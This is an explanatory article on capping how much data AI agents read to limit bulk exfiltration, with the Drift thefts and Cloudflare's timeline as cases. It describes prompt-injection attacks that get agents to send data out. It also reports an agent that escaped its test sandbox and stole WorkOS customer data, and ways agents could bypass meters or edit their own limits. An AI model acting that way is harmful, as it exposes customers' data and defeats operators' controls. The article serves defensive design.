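# Limiting how much data an AI agent can read, as a defence against bulk exfiltration

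## How an agent session can leak data in bulk

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can search a mailbox, query a database or send a message. Companies connect agents to their business data because the work needs it, but with that access an agent can copy out much more than any one job requires in minutes. Bulk exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of a large part of a data store, rather than a single record or password.

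An operator can use three controls against bulk leaks. They can limit how much an agent reads before the software refuses or asks a person to confirm, watch for unusual reading, and inspect outgoing messages for sensitive data that the agent has just read. An ordinary job shows where each control applies.

### From a customer's question to a reply

For example, a shop with 40,000 customers might use an AI agent to answer support email. A customer writes to ask why her order is late. Her message starts an agent session, which is one continuous run of the agent on a task, including the tool calls it makes and the data it has read so far. A tool call is a request by the agent to outside software. Here, the model writes a query for the customer's row in the database. Ordinary software around the model runs the query and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model works from at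 each step. The row holds her name, address, telephone number and past orders. The model picks out the parcel number, then makes a second tool call to ask the carrier where the parcel is and a third to send the reply.

The whole session runs under the authority of a principal (a person, account or service). A support assistant's principal is often a single service account, so the database logs the same name no matter which customer wrote in.

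Everything the query returns normally stays in the context for the rest of the session, whether or not the reply needs it. The query can also return far more data than the question requires. If it leaves out the condition that selects one customer, the same tool returns 40,000 rows. If the reply then goes to an address outside the company, the same mail tool sends those rows out. None of this requires a break-in, and each step looks like the assistant's routine work.

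An attacker can cause this through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text the attacker has planted and follows it as if it were an instruction. The text could be in the customer's email or in any web page or attachment the assistant opens.

Sometimes the agent's own user is the one stealing the data. For example, a salesman about to join a competitor might use his own account to ask the agent for the name and telephone number of every customer in his region. The request comes from a legitimate user and contains no hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for them doesn't stop the agent from carrying it out.

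A leak can also begin without malicious intent, when an agent reads far more than its task needs. To find one customer with a misspelt name, it may fetch a whole table of 40,000 rows because that is the quickest way to get an answer. A single misdirected message could then leak every row. Routine large reads also make deliberate exfiltration harder to notice. A limit on reading applies in all these cases because it does not depend on why the agent is reading the data.

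### Three conditions for theft by injection

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has given the most widely used account of when such an attack leads to data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Prompt injection works because a model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched material as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably determine which instructions to follow based on where they came from.

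The shop's assistant meets all three conditions because its job requires it to use the customer table, read email from strangers and send replies. Blocking every channel through which data could leave is also difficult. Willison counts any web request as a possible channel, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. He lists seventeen products and features, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, against which researchers had reported attacks of this type. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that the attack had used. He is sceptical of filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

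Newer models still have this problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Check Point in which ChatGPT fetched a victim's email from a connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within one ordinary reply. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw.

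Willison's conditions determine whether data can leave, but not how much. An agent that forwards one password-reset email meets them just as fully as one that forwards the entire mailbox. Read limits are designed on the assumption that some injection will succeed, and they cap how much data is lost when it does. They do almost nothing to stop a thief who wants one particular password.

### Why permissions do not settle the matter

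Denying the assistant permission to read data it does not need helps, but permissions cover objects and operations, such as reading the customer table, rather than the amount of data read. The assistant needs the same permission to answer a question about one late parcel as to copy all 40,000 rows.

Discretionary access control is the common arrangement in which anyone who has access to information may also pass it on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* notes that users under this arrangement are "not constrained with regard to what actions they can take with information" they may already read.

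Snowflake, a cloud database company, sells a feature that limits agents' permissions. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, an agent acting for a user inherits all of that user's privileges by default, which can include administrator roles and write access to production databases. An administrator can attach a scope that lists the permitted operations and the databases they apply to. The agent can then do only what both the user's privileges and the scope allow, and it cannot loosen the scope from inside the session.

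This limits how much data an agent can leak. If the scope allows three approved databases, the worst case is the loss of those three. Snowflake also advises administrators to mask sensitive columns whenever an agent is active. But a scope can only restrict privileges, databases, schemas, objects and roles, not the number of rows an agent reads. The ready-made read-only scope still lets an agent select from any table in the account that the user's own roles can access, so it prevents the agent from deleting the customer table but not from reading all of it. The scope also applies only while Snowflake detects that an agent is active, which for outside agents depends on how they connect.

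In the common case where a session serves a single customer who has proved her identity, finer permissions can prevent bulk theft by restricting the session to her rows. A shop that can do this should do so before considering read limits. This approach doesn't work when nobody can specify the necessary rows in advance. A staff member searching for a customer by a half-remembered surname needs access to all customers to find one, and an analyst calculating average delivery time by region may have a good reason to read every row. Such tasks require broad permissions, so only the amount of data actually read distinguishes normal use from theft.

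### Older relatives of the control

Database administrators had this problem long before language models. The September 2020 edition of the NIST catalogue includes a control called "Data Mining Protection" (AC-23). Its techniques include "limiting the number and frequency of database queries to increase the work factor" for anyone trying to learn what a database contains, restricting the types of answer a query can get, and "notifying personnel when atypical database queries or accesses occur". The text also mentions insiders who gather an organisation's information in order to remove it. Much of the present design applies the same techniques to an agent session instead of an insider.

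However, AC-23 gives little specific guidance. Its binding sentence requires an organisation to use techniques of its own choosing for data stores of its own choosing, and query limits appear only as examples in the discussion, with no figures. CSF Tools' *AC-23*, a reference page on the control, shows that it belongs to none of NIST's low, moderate, high or privacy baselines, the standard sets of controls from which organisations start. A company can therefore follow a baseline fully and still have no limit on reading. The phrase "work factor" means that such limits make copying slower and more laborious, and NIST does not claim that they make it impossible.

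The other precursor is data loss prevention software, which companies have long run on mail servers, laptops and web gateways. It scans outgoing messages and files for patterns such as payment card numbers, or for passages from registered documents, and blocks the message or raises an alarm if it finds a match. It works from a list drawn up beforehand and generally has no record of what the sender has just read. An agent's tool calls provide that record, and an outbound check can use it.

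### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The best-documented bulk theft through an AI product's access to business data took place in August 2025. It involved Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Drift uses OAuth tokens, which let one application access another without a password, to connect to Salesforce, where many of these businesses keep customer records and support tickets. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole these tokens.

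Google's threat analysts report that attackers copied "large volumes of data" from numerous companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Their report reproduces a query for up to 10,000 support cases at a time. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

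The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was one of the victims and published its own log. The times below, in UTC, come from Cloudflare (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and lists the types of data in it |
| 13–14 August | The intruder runs a broad query on support cases, counts accounts, contacts and users, and looks up the platform's request limits |
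| 16 August, 19:28 | The intruder counts the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | A bulk export job copies the text of the cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | The intruder deletes the job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account |
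| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

The main copy took 202 seconds, and Cloudflare learned of it from its suppliers six days later, on 23 August. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, says it also learned of the problem that day. Salesloft's alert of 20 August had asked customers to reconnect the two applications but did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out.

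Cloudflare does not say how many cases the intruder took. It reports that the stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had pasted into support tickets. It found them by scanning the text for patterns, much as data loss prevention software does before text leaves an organisation, and replaced them all. The request limits that the intruder looked up did not stop the export.

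The amount of data available to read also mattered. Akamai, another affected company, lost only a limited set of ticket data. In *Breach Highlights AI and API Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chains*, Ferrusi Ross (2025) attributes this to Akamai deleting personal and other sensitive data from tickets 120 days after they close.

The thieves used the chat agent's credentials to read the data, but not the agent itself. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that they automated the work with a Python tool, and the client names in Cloudflare's log also suggest scripts. A read counter inside the agent's own software would therefore have stayed at zero, while a counter at the data store that tracked the Drift account would have registered the whole export.

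In April 2026, the cloud company Vercel disclosed another case of stolen access, an intrusion into some of its internal systems. Willing (2026), in *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools*, links the intrusion to a third-party AI tool and compromised credentials.

### A case in which an agent did the reading

In October 2026 an AI agent itself stole data in bulk, though it was run by an outsider and not by the victim. A security researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX, an open-source program whose agents plan and execute attacks on computer systems for authorised testing. The agent left its isolated test environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which supplies tools to software developers. This is WorkOS's account, as reported in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).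 An independent forensic firm matched the researcher's records against WorkOS's logs, but nobody has published how the agent got out of the test environment.

Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* lists four faults that WorkOS found on its own side: an interface open to the internet, a guessable development credential that still worked in production, no limit on requests, and late detection. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and the mass retrieval was on 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system that day, but the download had already finished, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). The agent had taken customers' names, email addresses and telephone numbers, and parts of sales and support conversations. The researcher says he deleted the data and shared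 it with no one.

The evidence here that a company's own agent can be talked into emptying a database comes from demonstrations such as Check Point's, not from either of these thefts. But the speed of the thefts is still relevant. Help Net Security also reports Microsoft's description of an ARTEX agent that went from searching for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes. The Cloudflare export took less than four. At that pace, an employee who notices heavy use will usually be too late, so the software that answers the queries has to count how much data it returns and stop at a limit.

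## What to count and where to count it

A read meter adds up how much a session or principal has read. A read limit is the total at which the control takes effect. Before setting a limit, a designer has to choose what the meter counts and where it runs. A poor choice of either lets a thief take a lot of data while the total barely rises.

### Five units compared

The obvious units to count are queries, rows, distinct people, bytes, and records weighted by sensitivity. Suppose every row in the shop's database is 500 bytes. The sensitivity-weighted count includes each distinct record once, with a weight of 1 for an ordinary record and 1,000 for one that holds a password. These units would then give the following counts for four things the support assistant might read.

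| What the assistant reads | Queries | Rows | Distinct people | Bytes | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's row, fetched 20 times | 20 | 20 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| The whole customer table, in one query | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One support ticket with a password pasted into it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 if someone has labelled the password, otherwise 1 |
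| Average spending in each of three regions | 1 | 3 | 0 or 40,000 | about 60 | 0 or 40,000 |

The averages have two possible values because a meter can count either the people named in the answer or everyone whose data went into it.

Counting queries is the easiest method and the weakest. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own machine that limits calls to each tool. In a test with a limit of 30 calls a minute, the layer allowed the first 30 of 35 calls and refused the rest. Each call would count once, whether it returned one record or a whole table. At 10,000 rows a query, as in the Drift thefts, four queries copy the shop's whole customer table.

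Row counts catch a single large query, but they treat 20 reads of one record the same as reads of 20 different customers' records. Wu (2026) notes in *FactGate* that row counts also understate the data behind a one-row summary of millions of rows, and that byte counts depend on how the software encodes the data. Bytes are still the practical unit for mailboxes and file stores, which have no rows. Byte counts are misleading in a store that holds both files and database rows, because one 2-megabyte product photograph counts as much as 4,000 customer rows.

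The number of distinct people whose data the agent reads in a session is close to the number the shop would have to report after a breach. Counting them requires an identifier that stays the same across tables. The count doesn't cover source code or contracts, and it doesn't measure how much the agent read about each person.

For a customer database, the best main unit to count is the distinct record, identified by its key. A byte count can cover attachments and free text. A query count is also useful, because summaries can reveal data a little at a time.

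### Repeated reads and summaries

FactGate, Wu's prototype, sits between an agent and a company's reporting database. It gives every stored value an identity and keeps sets of values instead of running totals, so it counts a value against a task only the first time the task uses it. It keeps separate sets for the values shown in answers, the stored values used to produce those answers, and the search conditions and answers themselves.

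Wu illustrates this with a five-row table of IDs, departments and amounts. A query for the ID and amount of everyone in one department matches three rows. It counts as six shown values and twelve underlying facts: for each row, the row itself, the department the query tested and the two visible values. It also adds two entries for the condition and the answer. Asking for the IDs and the amounts again in two separate queries adds only two entries for the new answers, and an exact repeat adds nothing.

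Wu also ran a sequence of 100 queries under different kinds of budget, each set at 70% of what the full sequence would use. Under row and query budgets, the sequence obtained all 18 underlying facts within its reach, whatever the order of the queries. Under the set-based budget, it obtained only 12. This is a very small test of Wu's own system, but the cause is general. Repeated reads use up a plain counter without revealing anything new, so a limit loose enough to allow for them can also let new data through.

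Summaries are harder to count. In one of Wu's measurements, a query returned three rows that drew on 1,200,000 facts. If the meter counts everything behind an answer, an analyst who averages a whole table uses as much of the budget as one who copies it. Wu acknowledges that a budget large enough for the biggest permitted summary covers the whole table, so it no longer limits reading within that table.

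The size of the answer is the better measure for limiting bulk exfiltration, because three averages cannot contain 40,000 addresses. Two additions make this safer. An average over one customer is her own figure, so the meter should count a summary of very few people as a read of their records. The meter should also count distinct summary queries because, by Wu's calculation, a series of yes-or-no count queries can recover a 64-bit value in 64 steps, within FactGate's default budget.

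How much the agent reads also depends on where the calculation takes place. If the database works out the averages, the agent reads three rows, but if the agent fetches the table to work them out itself, it reads all 40,000. Giving the agent a tool that summarises data inside the database therefore reduces the reading it needs for legitimate work, so the limit can be lower.

With FactGate's exact accounting, queries took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as the same queries sent directly to the database, and FactGate accepted only 22 of 40 test queries written by a language model. The shop needs only a list of the customer numbers a session has already read. This list never exceeds 40,000 entries, and checking it takes little time.

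### Small data that matters a great deal

Every unweighted unit counts a ticket containing a password the same as any other ticket. Well before AI agents, *M-score* (2010), by Elovici and co-authors, proposed scoring the data a user has been shown by how much harm the user could do with it. *OCEAN* (2013), a study of personal data in open government databases, describes how the score works. The data's owner gives each possible value a sensitivity between 0 and 1, which can vary with context, and an adjustable setting controls how much the size of the table counts. *TM-Score*, by Vartanian and Shabtai, extended the idea to text. They argue that leak-prevention software overlooks insiders who gradually see more and more sensitive material that they have permission to read.

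*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) scores an AI agent by dividing the total weight of the forbidden disclosures the agent made by the total weight of all those it could have made. When this rate is well above the unweighted rate, the agent's disclosures are concentrated in the most sensitive fields. A read meter can use the same comparison. If a session has a weighted total of 1,002 after three records, it has read at least one heavily weighted record, which a plain count of three would not show.

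Weights only help if someone knows where the sensitive data is. The support cases stolen from Cloudflare held contact details, subject lines and the body of the correspondence, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). Someone setting weights from those headings would have no reason to expect API tokens in the cases. Cloudflare told customers to treat any logs, tokens or passwords they had shared in tickets as compromised. Even at 100 characters each, the 104 stolen tokens total about 10 kilobytes, or roughly 21 of the shop's customer rows. No usable volume limit would stop a read of that size. The defence is to remove credentials from free text when it arrives, or to give the whole text column a high weight.

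### Where to put the meter

The easiest place to set a limit is in the agent's own instructions, where an operator can tell it to read no more than a certain number of records. But this only asks the model to comply, and injected text can contradict it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested defences of this type. In 25 of the 509 cases where a model carried out a tool call, it had stated in the same response that the claim behind the call was forged. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, held back once they detected a forgery, but no defence in the instructions worked across all the models tested. The count therefore has to run in ordinary software that the model's text cannot change.

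That software can be the harness, which is the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It can also be the tool's own code, a gateway that tool traffic passes through, or the data store. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and worked out which of them a control can check from different positions:

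- A control in the harness checks five paths. It has the tool's name, the arguments and the session to work with.
- A plain gateway checks one, tool calls sent over HTTP. It checks three if local tool connections also go through it.
- A control in the operating system's kernel could check 13. It records only low-level events such as file paths and network addresses, with no tool or session attached, so it can't count customers.

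Five of the 15 paths bypass every position outside the kernel. They include a tool's own direct file and network operations, and background processes that keep running after a call ends. Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the paths and derived the results for the rest by analysis. The product they used in the kernel run missed all seven tool calls, so real coverage can be well below what a position allows in principle.

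The main danger to a read meter is an agent that can run its own code and holds the database password. It can connect to the database directly, so neither the harness nor the gateway counts what it reads. The operator should keep the password in the tool server, out of the agent's reach, and block other network routes. In the guardscope tests, a network rule of this kind stopped both direct connections.

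An agent must also be unable to edit the limit. AgentWall keeps its policy in a file on the user's machine and applies changes immediately, so the operator has to make sure the agent cannot write to that file. L3M, a system for running agents described in an Amazon paper of the same name (Eisenach, George et al., 2026), stores each agent's budget in a record that the agent never writes.

A meter in the tool's code can combine a query's result with the user and the task. Arcjet's *How to Stop AI Agents Accessing Data They Should Not*, a security vendor's guide, gives sample code that deducts from the user's allowance before the query runs, based on the number of rows requested. This deducts too much when a search requests 50 rows and finds two, and too little when a query returns more rows than requested. FactGate avoids both errors by running the query first and holding back the result until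 it has worked out how much to deduct. Arcjet also warns that its direct check allows the read if the check itself fails, unless the developer's code tests for that failure, as the sample does.

The meter should count all the data the tool moves, including data the model never reads. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a tool that returns up to 50 rows to the client program but shows the model only three while the model checks its query. A meter that counted only the text in the model's context would miss most of those rows. The gap is largest with an export tool, which can write a whole table to a file and return only "done" to the model.

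A meter in the data store counts reads by every route to that store, including the one the Drift thieves used, and an agent without administrator rights can't switch it off. But the store may not record which session or user a query came from, and it can't count reads from copies held elsewhere, such as a search index or last week's export. The practical arrangement is to count per session in the tool's code and per account in the data store, so that the store's meter still counts queries that bypass the tool.

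### Whose reading it is

A meter that counts how much each principal reads must take the principal's identity from the authenticated session, never from an argument the model supplies. If the tool accepts a user ID as an argument, an agent misled by injected text can enter someone else's ID and draw on that user's unused allowance. Arcjet points out that where rules differ between users, an agent that can set its own identity can also choose its own policy.

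Existing software can enforce this. Google's *AuthServices*, part of the documentation for its database toolbox, describes a setting that replaces an argument in the tool call with a field from the user's login token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* shows a developer using this setting to fill in the user ID and the tenant ID, which identifies the customer organisation the user belongs to. The server should also assign the session number, because a model that could supply a new one could reset the session's count.

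The identity then has to reach the data store. Oracle distinguishes the database account that runs a query, the outside identity that logged in to the database, and the end user the agent's tool is working for. Its tool server passes the end user's details along with the query. Without those details, a meter in the database combines the reads of everyone who shares the service account.

The shop's assistant has no authenticated customer, because anyone can put another person's name on an email. Its meter has to rely on the service account and on a session number that the server assigns when the email arrives.

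### Why the count belongs at the read

Appendix C of the L3M paper explains why counting has to begin before the agent sends data, even though only data that leaves can do harm. The design uses sensitivity labels, tags such as "payroll" that follow data to whatever has read it. For each label K, it keeps two running totals: ingress[K], the bytes of K that have entered the agent's state, and egress[K], the bytes the agent has sent while holding any data labelled K.

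An agent's output can depend on secret data only through what the agent has taken in. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, holds that processing data cannot add information about its source. In symbols, with I for the amount that one thing reveals about another:

I(secret; output) ≤ I(secret; state) ≤ bytes of K that entered the state

A model can translate, summarise or encode what it has read, and afterwards nothing in the outgoing text reliably shows where it came from. At the read, the software still knows the source. The design therefore labels data on the way in and charges each outgoing request at its full size to every label the agent holds. Combining the two totals gives the bound:

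leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K])

Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads 64 bytes of non-public data and then sends two 50-byte requests. It has sent 100 bytes, but it can have leaked at most 64, because it read no more than that. The maximum leak therefore has to be calculated as the smaller of total bytes read and total bytes sent. Taking the smaller figure for each request separately and adding the results gives 100 bytes, which overstates the possible loss.

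The bound also applies to what the agent sends. If the shop's assistant reads the whole 20-megabyte customer table but sends only a 300-byte reply, that reply can contain at most 300 bytes of customer data. The same bound justifies counting a summary by its own size, as long as the database does the calculation.

The paper proposes this design, but the implemented version of L3M does not include it. There are no measurements of how well it works or how often it would interrupt ordinary tasks.

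The bound also fails if any path into or out of the agent isn't metered. The design doesn't count text from the trusted software itself, such as the system prompt or a clock reading. It counts an outside path that matches no labelling rule as "NonPublic", the most restrictive label, and never as zero. L3M sends each type of access through a single component, so its designers can list every path, and a new tool would be metered as soon as someone registered it. Most companies' agents run on software with no such list, and the five unchecked paths in guardscope show how much a meter could miss.

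Information can also pass without any data being returned. For example, a customer search that finds no rows reveals that the person is not a customer. FactGate therefore counts empty answers toward its limit. L3M's threat model leaves out side channels, such as information carried by the timing of an action.

### Where the bound is weak

The bound limits how much information is lost, but not its value. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it may publish. For a 40-byte key, the bound is 40 bytes, which is accurate but doesn't protect the key's owner.

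A small amount of data can also cover many people. If a name and telephone number take 40 bytes, the names and numbers of all 40,000 customers fit into 1.6 megabytes. If an agent reads the whole table and sends a 2-megabyte attachment, the upper bound on what it leaked is a tenth of the table by size, but the attachment could hold every customer's name and number. This is another reason to count distinct people as well as bytes when the agent reads data.

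Long sessions loosen the bound because the totals only grow. Suppose the assistant answers 200 emails in one session, reading one 500-byte row and sending one 500-byte reply for each. By the end, the bound is 100,000 bytes, even if every reply was correct. If each email instead gets a new session with an empty context, the bound is 500 bytes per session. The account's total must still carry over between sessions, or a thief could keep starting new ones.

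Some tasks require an agent to read and send a lot of data. An agent that moves a 20-megabyte table of customer records from one system to another has to read and send all 20 megabytes, so the bound equals the whole table and gives no protection. An operator can restrict such an agent to one approved destination, or give the reading and the sending to separate agents and control what passes between them.

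## Setting the limits

A read limit needs a maximum amount of data and a span over which reads are counted, such as one tool call, one session or one day. The span matters as much as the maximum, because an agent limited to 100 records per call can still copy the whole table if it can make any number of calls.

### Limits per call, per session and per day

A per-call limit caps what one tool call can return. It is the easiest limit to build because the software doesn't have to store anything between calls, and it reduces the damage when a query accidentally omits the condition that selects one customer. MongoDB's tool server for agents returns at most 100 documents (MongoDB's word for records) and 16,777,216 bytes per query. MongoDB built these limits to stop the server running out of memory, not to stop theft. When a query reaches either limit, the server returns what it has collected so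 far. In its documentation, MongoDB suggests follow-up calls to get the rest.

Google's server for BigQuery, its data warehouse, has a similar gap. According to Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server*, a query returns at most 3,000 rows and the server doesn't limit the number of calls, though BigQuery's general quotas still apply. Fourteen calls would be enough to retrieve a row for each of the shop's 40,000 customers.

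A per-session limit counts everything the agent reads in one session, so splitting a large read into many calls doesn't get around it. The count depends on a reliable session ID. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In its July 2026 version, each request carries all the information the server needs, and Google Cloud notes that requests no longer need the protocol's session ID. A tool server that used that ID to count reads now has to get a session ID from the trusted software that runs the agent.

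A daily limit per principal counts reads across sessions, so it still applies to a thief who keeps starting new ones. Arcjet notes that with any fixed window, a client can use its full allowance just before the reset and again just after it. A limit of 2,000 records a day that resets at midnight therefore allows 4,000 records within a few minutes. A sliding window reduces this problem by counting part of the previous window. In Arcjet's version, half of the previous window's requests still count when the current window is half over. At that point, a client with a limit of 100 that made 50 requests in the last window and 50 in this one has used 75.

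### The token bucket

A token bucket allows short bursts of reading but holds down the average. The bucket starts with C tokens, and each record read uses one. The software adds r tokens a minute until the bucket is full again at C. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait. This gives a simple bound:

records read in t minutes ≤ C + rt

Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the same bound for traffic on a computer network.

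Arcjet's sample code for an agent that reads customer data sets C at 60 rows and r at 20 rows a minute for each user. A user's agent can therefore read 60 + 20 × 60 = 1,260 rows in the first hour and 60 + 20 × 1,440 = 28,860 in the first day. Copying the shop's whole customer table would take about 33 hours. One request cannot use more tokens than the bucket holds, so C also limits each call to 60 rows.

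The capacity limits how much a thief can take at once, but the total over a day depends almost entirely on the refill rate. Only 60 of the 28,860 rows available in the first day come from the capacity. A bucket that looks strict in a one-minute test can therefore still allow a large theft over a day.

The bucket also refills at night. If an employee's agent normally reads 500 records during an eight-hour day, the bucket has to refill at about one record a minute. Over 24 hours, that rate allows about 1,440 records, nearly three times what the agent normally reads. Adding a daily limit removes the surplus.

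### Multiplying two caps

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a prototype called ARM that checks each tool call before it runs. ARM blocks any text argument longer than 10,000 characters, as a defence against bulk exfiltration, and more than 100 calls to the same tool in one session, as a defence against runaway agents. Together, these caps still allow an agent to send 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 characters through one argument of one tool. At 40 characters per customer, that is enough for the names and telephone numbers of 25,000 of the shop's 40,000 customers.

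ARM has tighter caps for fields that Chinaei considers likely routes for a leak. Fields with names such as "note" or "comment" can hold 100 characters, and optional text fields can hold 50. Over 100 calls, that allows 10,000 and 5,000 characters respectively, enough for data on 250 and 125 customers. But an email tool has to accept a long message in its main text field, so the total of a million characters still applies to email.

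These caps limit only what the agent puts into a tool call, not what the call returns. A 20-character search request passes all of them and could return the whole customer table. The paper gives no evidence for the values of 10,000 and 100, because its three test attacks send only short messages. An operator who adopts caps like these should multiply them and compare the product with the size of the data store.

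### A worked example

The following company and its figures are invented. It holds 2,000,000 customer records. It has 250 principals, each an employee with an AI agent, and each runs 20 agent sessions a day, which makes 5,000 sessions. The company has measured how many records these sessions read:

| Measure | Records read per session |
|---|---|
| Median | 12 |
| Mean | 25 |
| 99th percentile | 180 |
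| 99.9th percentile | 900 |

The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of sessions do not exceed. The mean is about twice the median because a few very large sessions pull it up, so a rule such as "four times the mean" doesn't show how many sessions the limit will interrupt. A percentile does. A limit of 180 interrupts 1% of the 5,000 sessions, and a limit of 900 interrupts 0.1%.

| Limit per session | Sessions interrupted per day | Most one principal can read in 20 sessions | Time for one principal to read the whole table |
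|---|---|---|---|
| 180 records | about 50 | 3,600 records | about 556 days |
| 900 records | about 5 | 18,000 records | about 111 days |

Without a limit, one session could copy the table in minutes. The times in the last column assume that every session stops just under the limit, no record comes up twice, and nobody notices the copying.

The 556-day estimate is also based on 20 sessions a day, but a session limit doesn't restrict the number of sessions. At 200 sessions a day, exfiltration would take only 56 days. The company therefore also needs a daily limit for each principal.

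### Weighing false stops against losses

A false stop occurs when the control interrupts a legitimate session. Theft is rare, so nearly all of the 50 daily interruptions at the lower limit of 180 would be false stops. Each employee would have about one every five working days, compared with one every 50 days at the higher limit of 900. If a stop takes five minutes to resolve, the company loses about four hours of work a day at the lower limit and 25 minutes at the higher one.

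These interruptions can disrupt work enough to make a vendor change its product. In 2026 Salesforce announced that users would have to prove their identity again for report actions if more than a set time, between 2 and 120 minutes, had passed since their last check. Salesforce's *Balancing Security and Agility* acknowledges that the rollout in test environments caused "unintended friction". Some dashboards showed an error message because they could not display the prompt. Salesforce then limited the check to report exports and exempted mobile users, sessions with certain network restrictions and automated background jobs. The last exemption keeps scheduled reports running, but an agent that ran as a background job would presumably skip the check too.

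An operator can estimate whether a lower limit is worth its cost. Suppose a false stop costs $5 in staff time and the company works 250 days a year. Setting the limit at 180 records instead of 900 adds 45 false stops a day, which cost $56,250 a year. It also means a hijacked session can read at most 180 records, 720 fewer than before. If each exposed record costs the company $100, the lower limit saves up to $72,000 per incident. It then pays for itself if the company would otherwise have such an incident about every 15 months.

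This calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of how often incidents happen, and few companies have the data to estimate that. It also assigns every record the same cost, although an investigation is expensive even when the thief took only a few records.

The company can instead base the daily limit on the largest loss it is prepared to accept, dividing that number of records by the number of days a theft might go unnoticed. If it could accept losing 10,000 records and expects to notice a theft within five days, the limit is 2,000 records a day for each principal. The average employee's sessions read 500 records a day, so this leaves room for a busy day, and one principal would need 1,000 days to read the whole table.

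The number of days a theft is assumed to go unnoticed has to be realistic. Cloudflare took six days to learn that its data had been stolen. In that time, one principal in the invented company could read 21,600 records if the only limit were 180 per session, or 108,000 if it were 900. The daily limit of 2,000 would reduce both figures to 12,000.

### Different limits for different tasks

A single limit has to be high enough for the largest ordinary job, which leaves every smaller job with more than it needs. Suppose that of the 50 sessions a day that read more than 180 records, 45 are preparing monthly reports and five are handling unusual support cases. If reports have their own limit, a limit of 180 on all other work interrupts only those five sessions. A single limit of 900 would also interrupt five sessions a day, but it would let a support session that follows injected text read five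 times as much.

The report sessions still need a limit. If the database calculates the totals, a monthly report may need only a few dozen rows. If the report needs individual records, the company can give it its own account and a fixed recipient, and set the limit a little above the number of records it read last month.

The model must not choose the task type, just as it must not supply the user's identity. The software can determine the type from how the session began, for example with an incoming email or a scheduled job.

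A session's read limit should also depend on what else the session can do. Arcjet suggests that developers list the dangerous combinations of actions in their own application, such as a bulk read of customer data followed by any tool that sends data out. An analyst's session that can't send anything outside the company can reasonably have a higher limit than a session that answers email from strangers.

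A sample policy in Salesforce's training material limits data by role, blocking any report of more than 10 rows unless the user has the "Data Steward" profile. Under this policy, data stewards have no limit, so a thief who took over one of their accounts would have none either. A higher limit for that role would be safer than an exemption.

An operator can also set two limits for the same task. At the soft limit, the software asks for step-up confirmation or sends an alert, and at the hard limit it refuses to read more. With a soft limit of 180 and a hard limit of 900, about 45 sessions a day in the invented company would need confirmation and about five would reach the hard limit. The operator can then keep the lower limit without blocking everyone who passes it, provided that the confirmation is a real check.

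### Thresholds on existing platforms

Salesforce publishes one of the few default thresholds meant specifically to prevent bulk theft. A default transaction security policy requires another proof of identity when a user exports more than 10,000 records from the user interface. The policy is for customers who pay for the Shield or Event Monitoring products. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, enforcement began on 22 June 2026 in test environments and on 13 July in live ones.

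This default does little to limit an agent, because it covers exports people make through the user interface, while agents and other programs usually read Salesforce through its API. Salesforce's *Lead Data Export Policy Migration Example* shows that an administrator who wants to limit both needs two policies, each with its own condition on the number of rows. The default would not have applied to the Drift thieves, who used scripts. Even if it had, their queries for up to 10,000 cases would not have exceeded its threshold.

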